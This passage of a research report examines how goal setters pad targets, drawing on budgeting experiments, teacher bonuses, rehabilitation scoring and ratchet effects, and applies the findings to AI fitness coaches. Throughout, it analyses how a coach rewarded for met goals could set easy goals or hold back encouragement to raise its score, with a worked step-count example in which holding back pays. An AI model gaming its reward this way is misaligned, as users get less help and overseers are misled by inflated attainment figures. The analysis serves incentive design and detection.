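Some evidence suggests that high expectations lead people to drop out. The review *Relationship between Body Image and Body Weight Control in Overweight ≥55-Year-Old Adults* includes an Italian study of 1,785 patients with obesity. Each extra point of body mass index that a patient expected to lose in a year was associated with a 12 per cent higher risk of dropping out. For someone 1.70 metres tall, a point is just under three kilograms. Ambitious targets could both help the people who stay and push others to leave, so a coach's results should include the users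 who left.

Expectations also differ from goals. *Should providers encourage realistic weight expectations and satisfaction with lost weight* defines a goal as what a patient would ideally like to lose and an expectation as what she thinks she can lose. The Italian study measured expectations. A coach might therefore let someone keep a dream weight while being honest about how far she is likely to get this year.

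### Telling a useful small step from a padded goal

An easy goal is good coaching if it leads the user to do more later, but a coach may also choose one only because it is likely to count as met. A goal chosen for that reason can still help a nervous beginner, and an easy goal chosen to help the user can fail, so a particular goal should be judged by its effect. The coach's reason for choosing it helps predict what the coach will do next, because a coach that selects goals to improve its score will keep setting easy ones after they have stopped helping.

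Suppose a user walks 4,000 steps a day and her coach proposes 4,500. If the coach raises the goal to 7,000 by week twelve, she might then be walking 6,500 and missing the goal more often than not. If the goal stays at 4,500, she might be walking 4,600 and usually meeting it. The first week looks the same in both cases, and her attainment rate is higher in the second even though she walks less. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of her steps for all twelve weeks, along with each goal and when it changed.

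Even this record isn't enough, because a user who is still at 4,500 steps may have a coach that sets her goals too low, or she may have reached her limit. The most direct check is to randomly assign similar users easier or harder first goals and compare their steps three months later, including users who stopped using the app. If the users who started with easier goals end up walking more, the easy start was good coaching.

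A designer can get earlier evidence by asking users, before the week begins, how hard the goal looks. Gutt, von Rechenberg and Kundisch (2019), in *Goal Achievement, Subsequent User Effort and the Moderating Role of Goal Difficulty*, found that people who earned a badge put more effort into the next one only if the first had been a challenge. They attribute this to self-efficacy. A goal that the user would have met anyway may therefore fail to build the confidence that was the reason for setting it. The coach should also record how likely the user was to meet the goal without coaching.

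Designers can also commit a coach in advance to raising goals in small increments. The protocol for a trial in people with multiple sclerosis, *Increasing Physical Activity via Provider Support and Engagement*, raises the weekly step goal by 3 per cent after a week in which the user meets it in full, by 2 per cent if she reaches at least three quarters of it, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A user who met the goal every week would roughly double it over the 25 weeks, up to a ceiling of 10,000 steps a day. A coach bound by this rule could still start too low, but it would have to raise the goal as long as the user kept meeting it.

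### When the user prefers an easy goal

A user may understand all this and still want a goal of 4,500 steps when the coach estimates that she could manage 6,000. The coach has good reasons to agree. It is her time and her body, and she knows things about her week that the coach doesn't. Goal-setting theory also supports the lower goal, because a hard goal works only if she is committed to it, and she has just said that she isn't.

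The Dutch study is the best evidence on the other side. Among its least active users, those who set their own goals gained only 384 steps a week, which could easily be chance, while those who let the algorithm set them gained 5,095. Among the most active, those who set their own goals gained more (4,266 against 1,446), perhaps because the algorithm never set a goal above 8,000. These groups were small. Liu and colleagues also studied people who had asked for an algorithm, so their result is a reason to offer one to inactive users, but not to impose it on someone who objects.

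Some designs let the app and the user share the decision. *Personalized app-based coaching for improving physical activity in heart failure* describes a trial of an app for heart patients in which the weekly step goal depends on how much the patient walked and how willing she is to raise it. A coach that talks can also tell the user how much she would probably walk anyway, suggest a harder goal, explain why, and then accept her answer. It should ask for her preference before it mentions a number, because otherwise she may just repeat its suggestion. When safety is at stake, a clinician may need to overrule a patient who wants to do too much.

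If the user decides how hard her goal should be, the coach shouldn't earn a reward when she meets an easy goal she chose. Otherwise, the coach could steer her toward an easy goal by making the harder one sound unattractive.

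## Budget padding by managers who help set their own targets

An AI coach that is rewarded when users meet goals it helped choose is in much the same position as a manager whose bonus depends on meeting a budget she helped write. Accounting researchers have studied such managers for more than half a century, and their experiments give some idea of how much people pad budgets when doing so increases their pay.

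### Why firms ask managers for a target

In participative budgeting, managers help set the budget they are later judged by, which can be a figure for sales, output or costs. Firms do this mainly because managers know more than their superiors about what is achievable. *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, 2011) describes the practice as a way to obtain that knowledge for planning. Managers may also be more committed to a target they helped to set.

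Suppose a sales manager expects to sell 1,200 units next year, with a standard deviation of 100, while head office would guess 1,000. If she reports 1,200, the factory can plan for the right number, but she has only an even chance of reaching her target. If she reports 1,000, she has about a 98 per cent chance of reaching it, but the factory will probably make too few. *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization* (Schatzberg and Stevens, 2008) traces this conflict to economic models from the early 1980s. In those models, the firm and the manager can both gain when the firm asks her what she knows, but she has a reason to bias her answer once the firm uses it to evaluate her.

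Managers can pad a budget by understating what they will produce or overstating what it will cost. Researchers usually express this slack as a share of expected performance, so a sales manager who expects sales of 1,200 but reports 1,000 has built in about 17 per cent.

### What managers admitted

In 1970 Schiff and Lewin argued that managers can best achieve their personal goals with a slack budget, and so are likely to use their influence over the budget to get one. Onsi tested the idea three years later by asking managers. According to Schatzberg and Stevens, 80 per cent of the middle managers in his sample said they bargained for slack. This figure doesn't measure how much they padded their budgets. It is also self-reported, although people have little reason to confess to padding they haven't done.

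The top managers in Onsi's study said they had at least a "ballpark" idea of how much slack their budgets contained. A superior who knows roughly how much a manager pads can allow for it when planning, but she may then also mark down an honest figure from someone else. Merchant, who studied managers of profit centres in the 1980s, found that some corporations deliberately allowed slack as a reward for good performance.

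### What people do when padding pays

Interviews can't easily separate padding from caution or honest error, so accountants turned to experiments in which people propose a budget for a simple task and then do the task. *Participative Budgeting* (Young, 1985) describes one of the earliest. Participants played subordinates who had to state how much they could produce before being judged on it. *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack* (Stevens, 2002) reports that their attitude to risk had an important effect on how much they padded. Telling the superior what a subordinate could produce did not significantly reduce padding by itself, but it did make subordinates feel more pressure to be truthful, and those who felt more pressure padded less.

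Later experiments found surprisingly little padding. In a 1988 study by Waller, participants would have earned the most by setting a budget of zero, but on average they set it at 80 per cent of their estimated performance. Stevens suspected that the design of the experiments partly explained this restraint. In Waller's study, the experimenters counted participants' output in front of them, and several studies gave participants only one to three rounds to learn which budgets earned the most.

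Stevens therefore ran a more private experiment with 52 accounting students. They translated numbers into letters on a computer for three minutes at a time, and six correct letters made one unit. Each round paid $1.35 plus five cents for every unit above the student's own budget. A student who produced 15 units, about the average in the last round, would earn $1.35 with an honest budget of 15, $1.65 with a budget of 9, and $2.10 with a budget of zero. Stevens told the students that the company would like workers to budget the output they expected to produce, but that they could choose any figure.

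By the fifth and last round, the average slack was 41 per cent of expected output. It depended on what the experimenter, who played the manager, could see:

| What the manager saw | Average slack in the last round |
|---|---|
| The budget and the student's past output | 36% |
| The budget only | 26% |
| Neither | 60% |

Only the difference between 26 and 60 per cent was statistically significant. Individual students also varied widely around the averages, and every group included some who padded as much as possible and others who padded as little as possible.

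Even the students whose budgets nobody saw gave up money. One explanation is that they thought padding was wrong. Students who agreed afterwards that a low budget would be unethical had padded less, though people who had just padded may have been reluctant to call it unethical. Students who showed a stronger sense of responsibility on a personality test the day before also padded less, and the padding couldn't have influenced those results. Another is that some students hadn't yet worked out what paid best. In the fully private group, more students chose the maximum as the rounds went on, and Stevens notes that slack may still have been changing at the end.

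Experiments with cost budgets have found similar restraint. In a 2001 study by Evans and colleagues, participants who knew the true cost of production asked headquarters for money and kept whatever they did not need. Headquarters approved every request, but participants often asked for less than the maximum. Hobson and colleagues add that these participants did not lie more when lying paid better.

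Stevens paid his students more for every unit by which they beat the budget, so they could always earn more by setting a lower budget, down to zero. A coach that instead earns a fixed reward for each met goal gains almost nothing by lowering a goal that the user already meets 98 per cent of the time. The 41 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how much a coach would pad.

### What raises padding and what lowers it

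Private information and pay tied to the budget lead to the most padding when they occur together. Stevens describes an experiment by Chow and colleagues in which a truth-inducing scheme, a pay rule that rewards accurate forecasts most, reduced slack only when the worker knew something that the superior did not. Stevens's own experiment also included groups paid under such a rule. Their average slack, later published by Hobson and colleagues, was 3.6 per cent, compared with 41.1 per cent for the students in the table. "Paying for the outcome or for an accurate target" covers the problems with such rules.

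Participation can also reduce padding. *The Intervening Effect of Information Asymmetry on Budget Participation and Segment Slack* (2007) found that managers reveal private information while they discuss the budget, and that superiors who know more get budgets with less padding.

Concern for reputation lowers padding, but it depends on someone being able to notice the padding. The students in Stevens's study cared less about appearing to set appropriate budgets when the manager could see less, but their ethical concerns did not change significantly. Fairness also seems to help. *Do Perceptions of Fairness Mitigate Managers' Use of Budgetary Slack* (2004), a survey of managers who held private information, reports benefits from fair budgeting practices. In an experiment reported in *Can Honesty Reminders Reduce Dishonesty in Budgetary Slack?* (Cheng, Lim and Yuen, 2023), reminders to be honest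 and penalties both reduced slack, but penalties tended to make subordinates distrustful and resentful.

Ethical objections to padding are less dependable. Schatzberg and Stevens had 96 MBA students play at least 40 rounds, taking turns as the producer who proposed a budget and the manager who paid for the output. The students' ethical concerns had no significant link with padding. The researchers think that students who had seen heavy padding while playing the manager came to regard it as normal. Hobson and colleagues point out that these students, unlike those in Stevens's experiment, were not told that the firm wanted truthful budgets.

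People also find padding easier to justify when somebody else benefits from it. In *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting* (Church, Hannan and Kuang, 2012), participants played a division manager who could ask headquarters for more money than the division needed. Managers reported less honestly when a passive assistant shared the surplus than when they kept it all. Learning that the assistant preferred an honest report made them more honest. In *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty* (Church, Kuang and Liu, 2019), participants who requested resources in non-financial units were less honest when they profited through an intermediate step than when they profited directly.

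### How the form of the reward changes the target

The same amount of money can lead people to set different targets. *Productivity versus Efficiency*, a working paper by Andrassy, Brown and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which 171 business students counted how often a letter appeared in small grids. Before each of three rounds, the students chose one of ten target levels. Reaching the target paid $1.50 times the level ($9 for level 6), and missing it paid nothing.

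Some students had two minutes to finish as many grids as they could. The others had to finish twelve grids as quickly as they could. Level 6 meant twelve grids in two minutes for both groups. Even so, the students with a fixed number of grids chose target levels that were 12 per cent lower on average, after adjustment for skill, attitude to risk and a few other factors (5.50 against 6.24). Without adjustment, the gap was about 6 per cent. These students also rated the bonus as riskier and reached their targets less often, even though the targets were lower.

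The two scales were not perfectly matched. Level 10 required a grid every 7.5 seconds from students with fixed time, but one every 6.7 seconds from students with a fixed quota. Around level 6, where the averages lay, the difference was below 1 per cent, so the mismatch probably explains little of the result.

If people react the same way when setting their own goals, a user may choose a more cautious goal when a coach asks how fast she can walk three kilometres than when it asks how far she can walk in half an hour. A designer comparing two coaches by the difficulty of the goals their users choose should check that both coaches asked for the same kind of goal.

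Andrassy and colleagues attribute the low targets to a wish to avoid risk. But with an all-or-nothing bonus, even someone who doesn't mind risk may do best by aiming low. A student with an even chance of reaching level 6 would earn $4.50 on average by choosing it as her target. If her chance of reaching level 5 is 75 per cent, she would average $5.63 by choosing that instead. A system that maximises its average reward would also choose level 5. An ordinary reward for meeting the target would strengthen the incentive to aim low, because it is no larger for level 6 than for level 5.

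### When slack is useful

Slack can be a form of insurance. The sales manager who expects to sell 1,200 units would miss a target of 1,200 half the time through bad luck. A target of 1,100 would reduce that to about one year in six. Andrassy and colleagues distinguish this risk-reducing slack from rent-seeking slack, which managers create by misrepresenting what they know to extract more from the firm. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a target of 1,100 looks the same whichever motive led to it. Slack used as insurance also harms the firm when an overly cautious budget leads it to plan badly.

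A firm may also allow slack for its own benefit. Slack can absorb shocks when business is uncertain, and Merchant's field research suggests that superiors may permit it to encourage coordination, motivation and innovation. Managers may also work harder in return for slack. In Schatzberg and Stevens's experiment, the producer chose secretly between low effort, which cost five cents and yielded six units on average, and high effort, which cost 20 cents and yielded eight. At a budget of zero, the two extra units earned the producer ten cents more in bonus but cost 15 cents more, so a self-interested producer would choose low effort.

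When managers could reject a budget, slack fell by about half. But managers who accepted more slack received more effort from producers on average. This exchange left the managers better off without lowering the producers' expected earnings. A firm that removed all slack might therefore lose some effort it cannot observe.

### What carries over to an AI coach

None of these experiments involved an AI coach, so what follows is inference. Most padding occurs when managers have private information and are paid for meeting targets, and both conditions can apply to coaching. An employer who buys a coaching service may see only the share of goals met, while the vendor has every user's step history and can predict what each user will do. If the employer pays for met goals, the vendor is in the manager's position. The coach's developers are better placed to check its targets than a head office is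 to check a manager's, because they can record the data the coach used and make their own forecast from it, while a head office can't inspect everything a manager knows.

A coach has less reason than a manager to build in slack as insurance. A manager may have one budget a year and can lose her bonus after one bad year. A vendor with 10,000 users, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of meeting a goal, will nearly always have an attainment rate between 49 and 51 per cent, although a heatwave could still lower it by affecting everyone at once. But a user may need some slack herself, for instance in a week when she is likely to be ill. That slack should depend on how missing the goal would affect her, not on the coach's score.

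Guilt and reputation may not restrain an AI coach as they restrained the students. A language model may have learned a preference for honesty in earlier training, and an instruction not to pad might work like the reminders that Cheng and colleagues tested. But if the developers then reward the model when goals are met, the reward favours easier goals and could weaken that preference. The vendor's reputation could suffer, but only if its customers can detect padding.

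The people who build AI coaches can feel guilty about padding, but the experiments by Church and two sets of co-authors suggest they might find it easy to excuse. Users who enjoy success share the benefit, like the assistant who received part of the surplus, and a developer whose team looks good because attainment is high gains only indirectly.

Training may also search for easy goals more thoroughly than people do. Stevens's students had only five rounds to discover which budget paid best, whereas training can draw on many thousands of conversations. People's restraint in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that a coach with a similar incentive would hold back.

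## Teachers and therapists who set goals for other people

Some teachers and therapists set goals that a pupil or patient has to reach, and get credit when that happens. Their position is closer to a coach's than that of a manager who pads a budget, because the manager is lowering a target she has to meet herself.

### Paying teachers when pupils meet their targets

Many American school districts ask teachers to write student learning objectives, which are measurable targets for what pupils should achieve by the end of the year. Districts can calculate the effect on statewide test scores of only about 20 to 30 per cent of teachers, so they need another way to evaluate the rest. The targets also make use of what teachers know about their pupils. By 2015 about 30 states recommended or required such targets. But when districts judge teachers by targets the teachers wrote themselves, the teachers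 have a reason to set them low.

In *Making a Tough Choice*, Atteberry and LaCour (2021) examined the targets that teachers set in seven schools in the south-eastern United States between 2011 and 2015. The schools had many poor pupils and low test scores. Each autumn, teachers received a spreadsheet of their pupils' scores from the previous spring. By mid-November they had to choose a score for each pupil to reach on the state tests in English and maths, and on a second pair of tests called MAP, which schools use mainly to guide their teaching. Teachers set about 34,000 targets for 5,123 pupils over four years. Principals reviewed the targets, but nobody trained the teachers to set them.

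A teacher earned no bonus if fewer than half of her pupils met their targets. Otherwise, her bonus was $5,000 multiplied by the share of pupils who met them, so she earned $2,500 for 50 per cent and $4,000 for 80 per cent. The average base salary was about $49,500.

Under this rule, teachers could earn more by setting low targets. Suppose a teacher can predict her pupils' scores with a typical error of 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the accuracy of the researchers' statistical model. If she sets every target at her prediction, each pupil has an even chance of meeting it, and she has about an even chance of earning nothing. If she lowers the targets by half a standard deviation, about 89 per cent of her pupils should meet them and she would earn about $4,500.

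### How easy the targets were

Pupils met between 43 and 65 per cent of their targets, depending on the test. The targets and scores below are in standard deviations from the district average, and they are negative because these schools did worse than the rest of the district.

| Test | Targets met | Average target | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State test, English | 43% | −0.33 | −0.46 |
| State test, maths | 61% | −0.73 | −0.50 |
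| MAP, English | 60% | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| MAP, maths | 65% | −0.77 | −0.56 |

On three of the four tests, the average target was about 0.2 standard deviations below pupils' later scores. This gap is modest, given that teachers could have set almost any target.

The attainment rate alone can't show whether a target was easy, because good teaching may help a pupil meet a hard one. Atteberry and LaCour therefore predicted each pupil's score from earlier test results and background characteristics, and subtracted the prediction from the target. They call the difference the target's ambitiousness. If the model predicts −0.4 and the teacher chooses −0.9, the ambitiousness is −0.5.

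Median ambitiousness was 0.27 for state English and close to zero for the other tests, so the typical teacher set targets close to the model's prediction or somewhat above it. But the targets varied widely. In state maths, the standard deviation of ambitiousness was 0.83, and some targets were more than a full standard deviation above or below the prediction.

A target below the prediction may be realistic rather than padded if the teacher has information the model lacks, such as that a child has just lost a parent. The measure can also mislead when a target is above the prediction, because a teacher whose pupils usually beat their predictions can set such a target without stretching anyone. Teachers whose earlier pupils had done better than predicted set more ambitious targets, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.50. One could calculate the same measure for an AI coach by subtracting a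 user's predicted steps from her goal, but it wouldn't account for what she had told the coach about her week unless the prediction did too.

Averages can also hide low targets for one group of pupils. Black, Latino and white pupils with similar earlier scores received broadly similar targets, but Asian pupils' English targets were lower than those of comparable white pupils, by 0.23 standard deviations on the state test and 0.47 on MAP. The finding is tentative because there were only 56 Asian pupils, but it is a reason to compare a coach's goals across groups of users who start from the same level.

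### What the teachers did in later years

The researchers grouped teachers by the bonus they earned in the first year. In that year, those who earned $4,000 or more set state maths targets about half a standard deviation below prediction, and nearly all their pupils met them. In the second year these teachers set somewhat harder targets, and 76 per cent of their pupils met them. By the fourth year their average target was above the prediction.

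Teachers who earned no bonus in the first year had set maths targets 0.60 standard deviations above prediction, and only 18 per cent of their pupils met them. The next year they lowered their targets but kept them above prediction, and 58 per cent of pupils met them. In state English, all the groups raised their targets in the second year, even the teachers who had just missed out on a bonus. Pupils met only 22 to 33 per cent of those targets, and the teachers then lowered their targets.

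The researchers had picked out these teachers because their first-year targets were extreme. A teacher whose targets vary from year to year will usually be closer to the average the next time, so some of the movement towards the middle would have happened even if no teacher had changed her mind about what a target should be. Some teachers who had found an easy way to earn the bonus may also have given it up because it felt wrong, but the movement alone doesn't show this.

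The yearly averages for state maths look much more like padding:

| School year | Average target | Average score | Targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | −0.24 | −0.53 | 38% |
| 2012–13 | −0.82 | −0.52 | 63% |
| 2013–14 | −1.04 | −0.51 | 76% |
| 2014–15 | −0.83 | −0.44 | 67% |

The attainment rate doubled in two years while scores barely changed. Teachers had good reason to lower the first year's targets, which were too hard, but they went on to set targets about half a standard deviation below pupils' scores. Anyone who saw only the last column would have thought maths teaching had improved dramatically.

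Most of the gap came from one middle school, which set 39 per cent of the state maths targets. Its targets averaged −1.21 and its pupils' scores −0.55. Across the other six schools, targets averaged about −0.42 and scores about −0.46, and pupils met roughly 46 per cent of the targets. The same middle school's maths teachers set their pupils' MAP targets only 0.17 below the scores, although those targets also counted towards the bonus. Greed alone would not explain why they set targets so much further below the scores on one test than on the other. They may have misread the scale of the state test, or copied each other.

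### Why there wasn't more padding

Principals may have stopped some teachers from setting low targets. But the principal of the largest school had more than 3,000 targets to review each year, and Atteberry and LaCour don't report how many targets principals sent back. Principals evidently let through many targets that were well below prediction.

Alternatively, teachers may have wanted the bonus but been unable to forecast well enough to secure it. Their targets came no closer to pupils' actual scores over the four years. Poor forecasting probably explains some of the missed bonuses, but it doesn't explain why so many teachers aimed at or above the prediction, because a teacher who cares mainly about the money and doubts her own forecast should aim lower.

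The remaining explanation is professional norms. Many teachers believe they should expect a lot of their pupils, and these schools were under pressure to raise test scores. Such norms would explain why the teachers who earned nothing in the first year still kept their maths targets above prediction, although pressure from principals could have had the same effect. The study has no data on teachers' motives, so it can't separate the two.

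### Whether higher targets raised scores

Among pupils with similar earlier scores and backgrounds, those with targets one standard deviation higher had final scores 0.17 to 0.47 standard deviations higher, depending on the test. The difference shrank to between 0.04 and 0.13 when the researchers compared the same pupil in different years, and was 0.22 when they compared the same pupil's four tests within one year.

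Teachers may have raised scores by setting higher targets, but they may also have set higher targets for pupils they already expected to do well. Comparing the same pupil across subjects removes many differences between children, but a girl who is better at English than at maths will tend to have a higher target and a higher score in English even if targets have no effect.

The yearly averages are also evidence against a large effect. State maths targets fell by 0.80 standard deviations between the first year and the third. If the weakest of the associations between similar pupils, 0.17, were entirely causal, scores should have fallen by about 0.14, but they rose by 0.02. In state English, targets rose by 0.37 in the second year and scores fell slightly. Something else might have offset the effect both times, but it seems more likely that the association mostly reflects what teachers knew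 about their pupils. A district could test this by randomly assigning higher targets to some pupils.

### Goal attainment scaling in rehabilitation

Goal attainment scaling lets therapists score very different goals, such as dressing unaided and driving, on one scale. Kiresuk and Sherman introduced it in 1968 to evaluate mental health services, and it later spread to rehabilitation. Before treatment, the team and the patient agree on a few goals and describe five possible results for each. *A systematic review to investigate the measurement properties of goal attainment scaling* (Gaasterland, Jansen-van der Weide and colleagues, 2016) gives the original definitions of the scores. A score of 0 is the expected result, +1 is more than expected and +2 is the best conceivable success, while −1 is less than expected and −2 is the worst outcome thought likely.

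*Goal Attainment Scaling (GAS) in Rehabilitation*, a practical guide by Turner-Stokes, describes a woman recovering from a stroke. She rated her shoulder pain 8 out of 10, and the team expected to reduce it to about 4. It fell to between 2 and 3, so that goal scored +1. She woke only once a night and dressed her upper body without help, as she had expected, so those two goals each scored 0. She had also hoped to drive, but her adapted car hadn't arrived, so that goal scored −1.

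The therapist then combines the scores:

T = 50 + 10 Σwᵢxᵢ / √((1 − ρ) Σwᵢ² + ρ (Σwᵢ)²)

Here xᵢ is the score for goal i, wᵢ is its weight, and ρ is the assumed correlation between goals, usually 0.3. If each score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the square root is the standard deviation of the weighted sum, so dividing by it gives T an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The woman's four scores add up to zero, so with equal weights her T is 50.

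The method depends heavily on the team setting expected results honestly. If the team had set each expected result one level lower, the same recovery would have scored +2, +1, +1 and 0, and T would have been 64.5. Turner-Stokes recommends checking the average T over many patients, because an average well above 50 probably means the team is setting its expectations too low.

The check is easy to run, but a team could pass it by mixing easy goals with a few impossible ones. T is also a poor measure of how well a treatment works, because two teams that forecast accurately will both average 50 even if one team's patients recover twice as much. Krasny-Pacini, Evans and colleagues (2016), in *Proposal of criteria for appraising Goal Attainment Scales used as outcome measures*, cite critics who argue that the method measures a therapist's ability to predict outcomes more than the outcomes themselves.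 Turner-Stokes recommends using standard measures alongside the method.

### Letting the team rate the difficulty

Therapists can also weight each goal by its importance times its difficulty, rating both from 0 to 3. In *Goal attainment scaling (GAS) in rehabilitation* (2009), a journal version of the guide, the patient rates the importance and the therapist or team rates the difficulty. The team therefore rates the difficulty of goals that it will later get credit for.

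All four of the woman's goals had a difficulty of 2. Her own ratings of importance raised T from 50 to 53.1, because pain mattered more to her than driving. If the team had rated the difficulty of the pain goal 3 and the driving goal 1, T would have been 55.5 for the same recovery.

A high difficulty rating also makes a missed goal lower the score more. If a patient has two equally important goals, misses the hard one (difficulty 3) by one level and beats the easy one (difficulty 1) by one level, T is 50 without weights and 44 with them. A team that expects to miss a hard goal would therefore get a higher score by rating it easy or leaving it out. Turner-Stokes may have this sort of problem in mind when she warns that weighting for difficulty can lead to "a perverse bias". She considers unweighted scores perfectly adequate. "Adjusting credit for the difficulty of the goal" covers methods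 that don't rely on the team's opinion.

### Who judges whether the patient met the goal

A therapist can also inflate attainment by scoring generously at the end. *Agreement between Two Different Scoring Procedures for Goal Attainment Scaling is Low* (Bovend'Eerdt, Dawes and colleagues, 2011) compared therapists' scores with an independent assessor's on 112 goals belonging to 29 patients, nearly all of whom had had a stroke. After six weeks, the therapists and the assessor scored the goals within 24 hours of each other, without seeing each other's ratings.

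The therapists' and assessor's T scores agreed poorly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement. For an individual patient, the therapists' score could easily be 26 points below the assessor's or 23 points above it. By comparison, a patient with four equally weighted goals who moves from one level below expectation to the expected level on all of them gains only 14.5 points.

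The therapists' scores were not higher on average, however, with a mean of 52.0 compared with the assessor's 53.5. Bovend'Eerdt and colleagues think the disagreement arose mainly because the assessor had met each patient only once before and often had to rely on what the patient said. Some tasks, such as climbing stairs or making a hot drink, were too risky to try.

This is reassuring about the therapists' marking, but they worked in a research trial and the paper mentions no reward for good scores. The comparison also started from goals the therapists had already written, so both sides could have agreed on the scores even if the goals were easy. The averages near 50 are better evidence that the goals weren't too cautious, although 29 patients are too few to rule out a small bias.

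Gaasterland and colleagues reviewed 58 articles and found too little good evidence to judge whether the method is valid. In *From Goals to Gains*, Iovoli, Rieger and colleagues (2026) studied 645 patients who had chosen goals with their therapists at a German outpatient clinic. Patients who came closer to their symptom goals also reported fewer symptoms on a standard questionnaire after treatment (a correlation of about −0.45). Goal attainment can therefore be informative about outcomes, at least when nobody is paid for it. But the patients filled in the questionnaire and helped to rate their own attainment, so a positive mood could have improved both scores.

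The therapists also seem to have influenced which goals patients chose. Differences between therapists accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in whether a patient chose a symptom goal, but that figure is shaky because only 25 patients chose none. For goals about relationships with other people, Iovoli and colleagues found practically no difference between therapists.

### Safeguards proposed for clinical trials

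Easy goals can make a treatment look effective in a trial if the people who write them know which patients will receive it. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues collected several ways to prevent this. Researchers can have the team set all the goals before they assign patients to a treatment, or hide the assignment from whoever sets the goals. A group can set the goals together, which may help avoid ones that are too simple. An independent reviewer can compare the goals' difficulty between the two arms of the trial, and someone outside the team can score the results.

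Researchers can ask a second, independent team to write its own goals for the same patients, since a real improvement should show up on both sets. They can also include control goals that the treatment isn't supposed to affect. If a memory programme appears to improve a patient's walking as much as her memory, something other than the programme is probably raising the scores.

The review turns these ideas into 17 quality criteria and suggests checking at least a fifth of the goals in a large trial. Few trials follow the recommendations, and Krasny-Pacini and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether following them makes the scores more valid or reliable. The coaching trials by Terblanche and colleagues would have been easier to interpret if goals had been set before randomisation and the researchers had scored those same goals at the end. Scoring the original goals is harder in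 everyday coaching, where revising the goal is part of the service.

### A goal that staff could fall back on

Staff can also earn credit by changing the kind of goal. State vocational rehabilitation agencies in the United States help disabled people prepare for and find work. For decades, a counsellor could close a case as successful by recording the client as an unpaid homemaker. According to *The Blind homemaker Closuere* (2020), this had been legitimate since 1920, and each state agency decided how to apply and justify it.

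The federal government also judged agencies by their success rates. An indicator in *Vocational Rehabilitation State Grants* counted the agencies where at least 55.8 per cent of the people served achieved an employment outcome, or 68.9 per cent at agencies for the blind. Homemaker closures presumably counted as employment outcomes, so a counsellor whose client had not found a job could still record a success by closing the case this way. Danek and Lawrence reported in 1985 that in one state, almost half of the women whose cases closed as homemakers had started with a different vocational goal. Some may have changed their minds or become too ill to work, but others may have been homemakers only in the agency's records.

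The Department of Education's *State Vocational Rehabilitation Services Program; State Supported Employment Services Program* (2016) changed the definition of an employment outcome to exclude unpaid work. Agencies had six months to finish existing homemaker cases, according to *Homemaker Services and Closure*, a policy document from North Carolina's health department. Counsellors could no longer use the homemaker category to record a failed case as a success, but they also lost the credit for helping a newly blind client who wanted to run her own home.

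## Targets that rise after success

A designer can stop a coach from choosing easy goals by using a rule to set them, such as making each week's goal equal to the previous week's average. But the coach still influences how much the user walks this week, and therefore how hard next week's goal will be. If its reward covers several weeks, it may get more reward by encouraging her less. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people hold back now because good results will raise their later targets.

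A Soviet factory that met or beat its plan got a higher target in later years, so its manager had less reason to try hard. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, traces the idea to writers on Soviet planning in the 1950s. American workers had noticed a similar problem. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, quote a worker from a 1931 study who concluded that the only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity".

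### What a good result costs later

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, put the manager's dilemma into a mathematical model. In a simple version, a factory earns a bonus b for each unit above its target, and the planner then raises the next target by a share λ of the excess. An extra unit earns b this year. It also raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on, and these increases eventually add up to one whole unit. The factory therefore pays back the entire bonus in the end, and gains only because it gets the money first. If it discounts future income at a yearly rate r, the extra unit is worth

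b × r / (r + λ).

If the discount rate is 10 per cent and the planner carries half of any excess into the next target, the factory keeps about 17 per cent of the bonus. If the planner carries over only a tenth, the factory keeps half of the bonus.

Weitzman's factory knows in advance how the planner will revise its targets. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) considers a planner who can't commit to a revision rule and will use whatever it learns. In the 1983 version of the paper, the planner pays each firm a lump sum plus a bonus per unit, and can't tell able firms from weak ones. To keep a weak firm producing, the planner has to offer terms that let it break even, and an able firm makes a profit on the same terms. Once a firm's output reveals that it is able, the planner changes the terms to remove that profit.

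An able firm can avoid this by producing as little as a weak one in the first period. Hiding its ability this way costs it some income now but protects its profit later. If the cost is low enough, all able firms hide, and if it is high enough, none do. At costs in between, each able firm hides with some probability. In the paper's numerical example, if an able firm is 25 per cent more productive than a weak one and the bonus stays the same, hiding costs a fifth of the profit it protects. The firm will then hide unless it cares very little about the second period.

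Freixas and colleagues found that the planner may need to pay a higher bonus in the first period than it would if there were no second, so that a firm loses more money by hiding how much it can produce. A coaching company could likewise give more credit for goals met early on. Like the planner, it would also find it hard to promise not to raise targets later, because after a month it has the user's step data and a reason to use them to set harder goals.

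### One good week

Suppose a user walks 5,000 steps a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1,500, and her first goal is 5,000. Her coach's reward each week is the share of days on which she meets her goal. In the first week, the coach can encourage her, which raises her average to 6,500 for that week, or leave it at 5,000. From the second week on, she averages 5,500 either way. Her second goal equals her first week's average.

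| What the coach does | Week | Goal | Her average | Days on which she meets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes her | 1 | 5,000 | 6,500 | 84% |
| Pushes her | 2 | 6,500 | 5,500 | 25% |
| Holds back | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Holds back | 2 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 63% |

Over the two weeks, the coach earns 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 by pushing her and 0.50 + 0.63 = 1.13 by holding back. Holding back earns slightly more, although she walks 1,500 fewer steps a day in the first week.

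The third week's results depend on whether goals can fall. If they can only rise, the user whose coach pushed her still has a goal of 6,500 and meets it on 25 per cent of days. The other user's goal rises to 5,500, which she meets on half of days. The coach now scores 1.63 by holding back and 1.35 by pushing. If goals can also fall to the previous week's average, both users have a goal of 5,500 in the third week and the coach's advantage from holding back stays at 0.04. A good week therefore hurts the coach's score much more when goals never fall.

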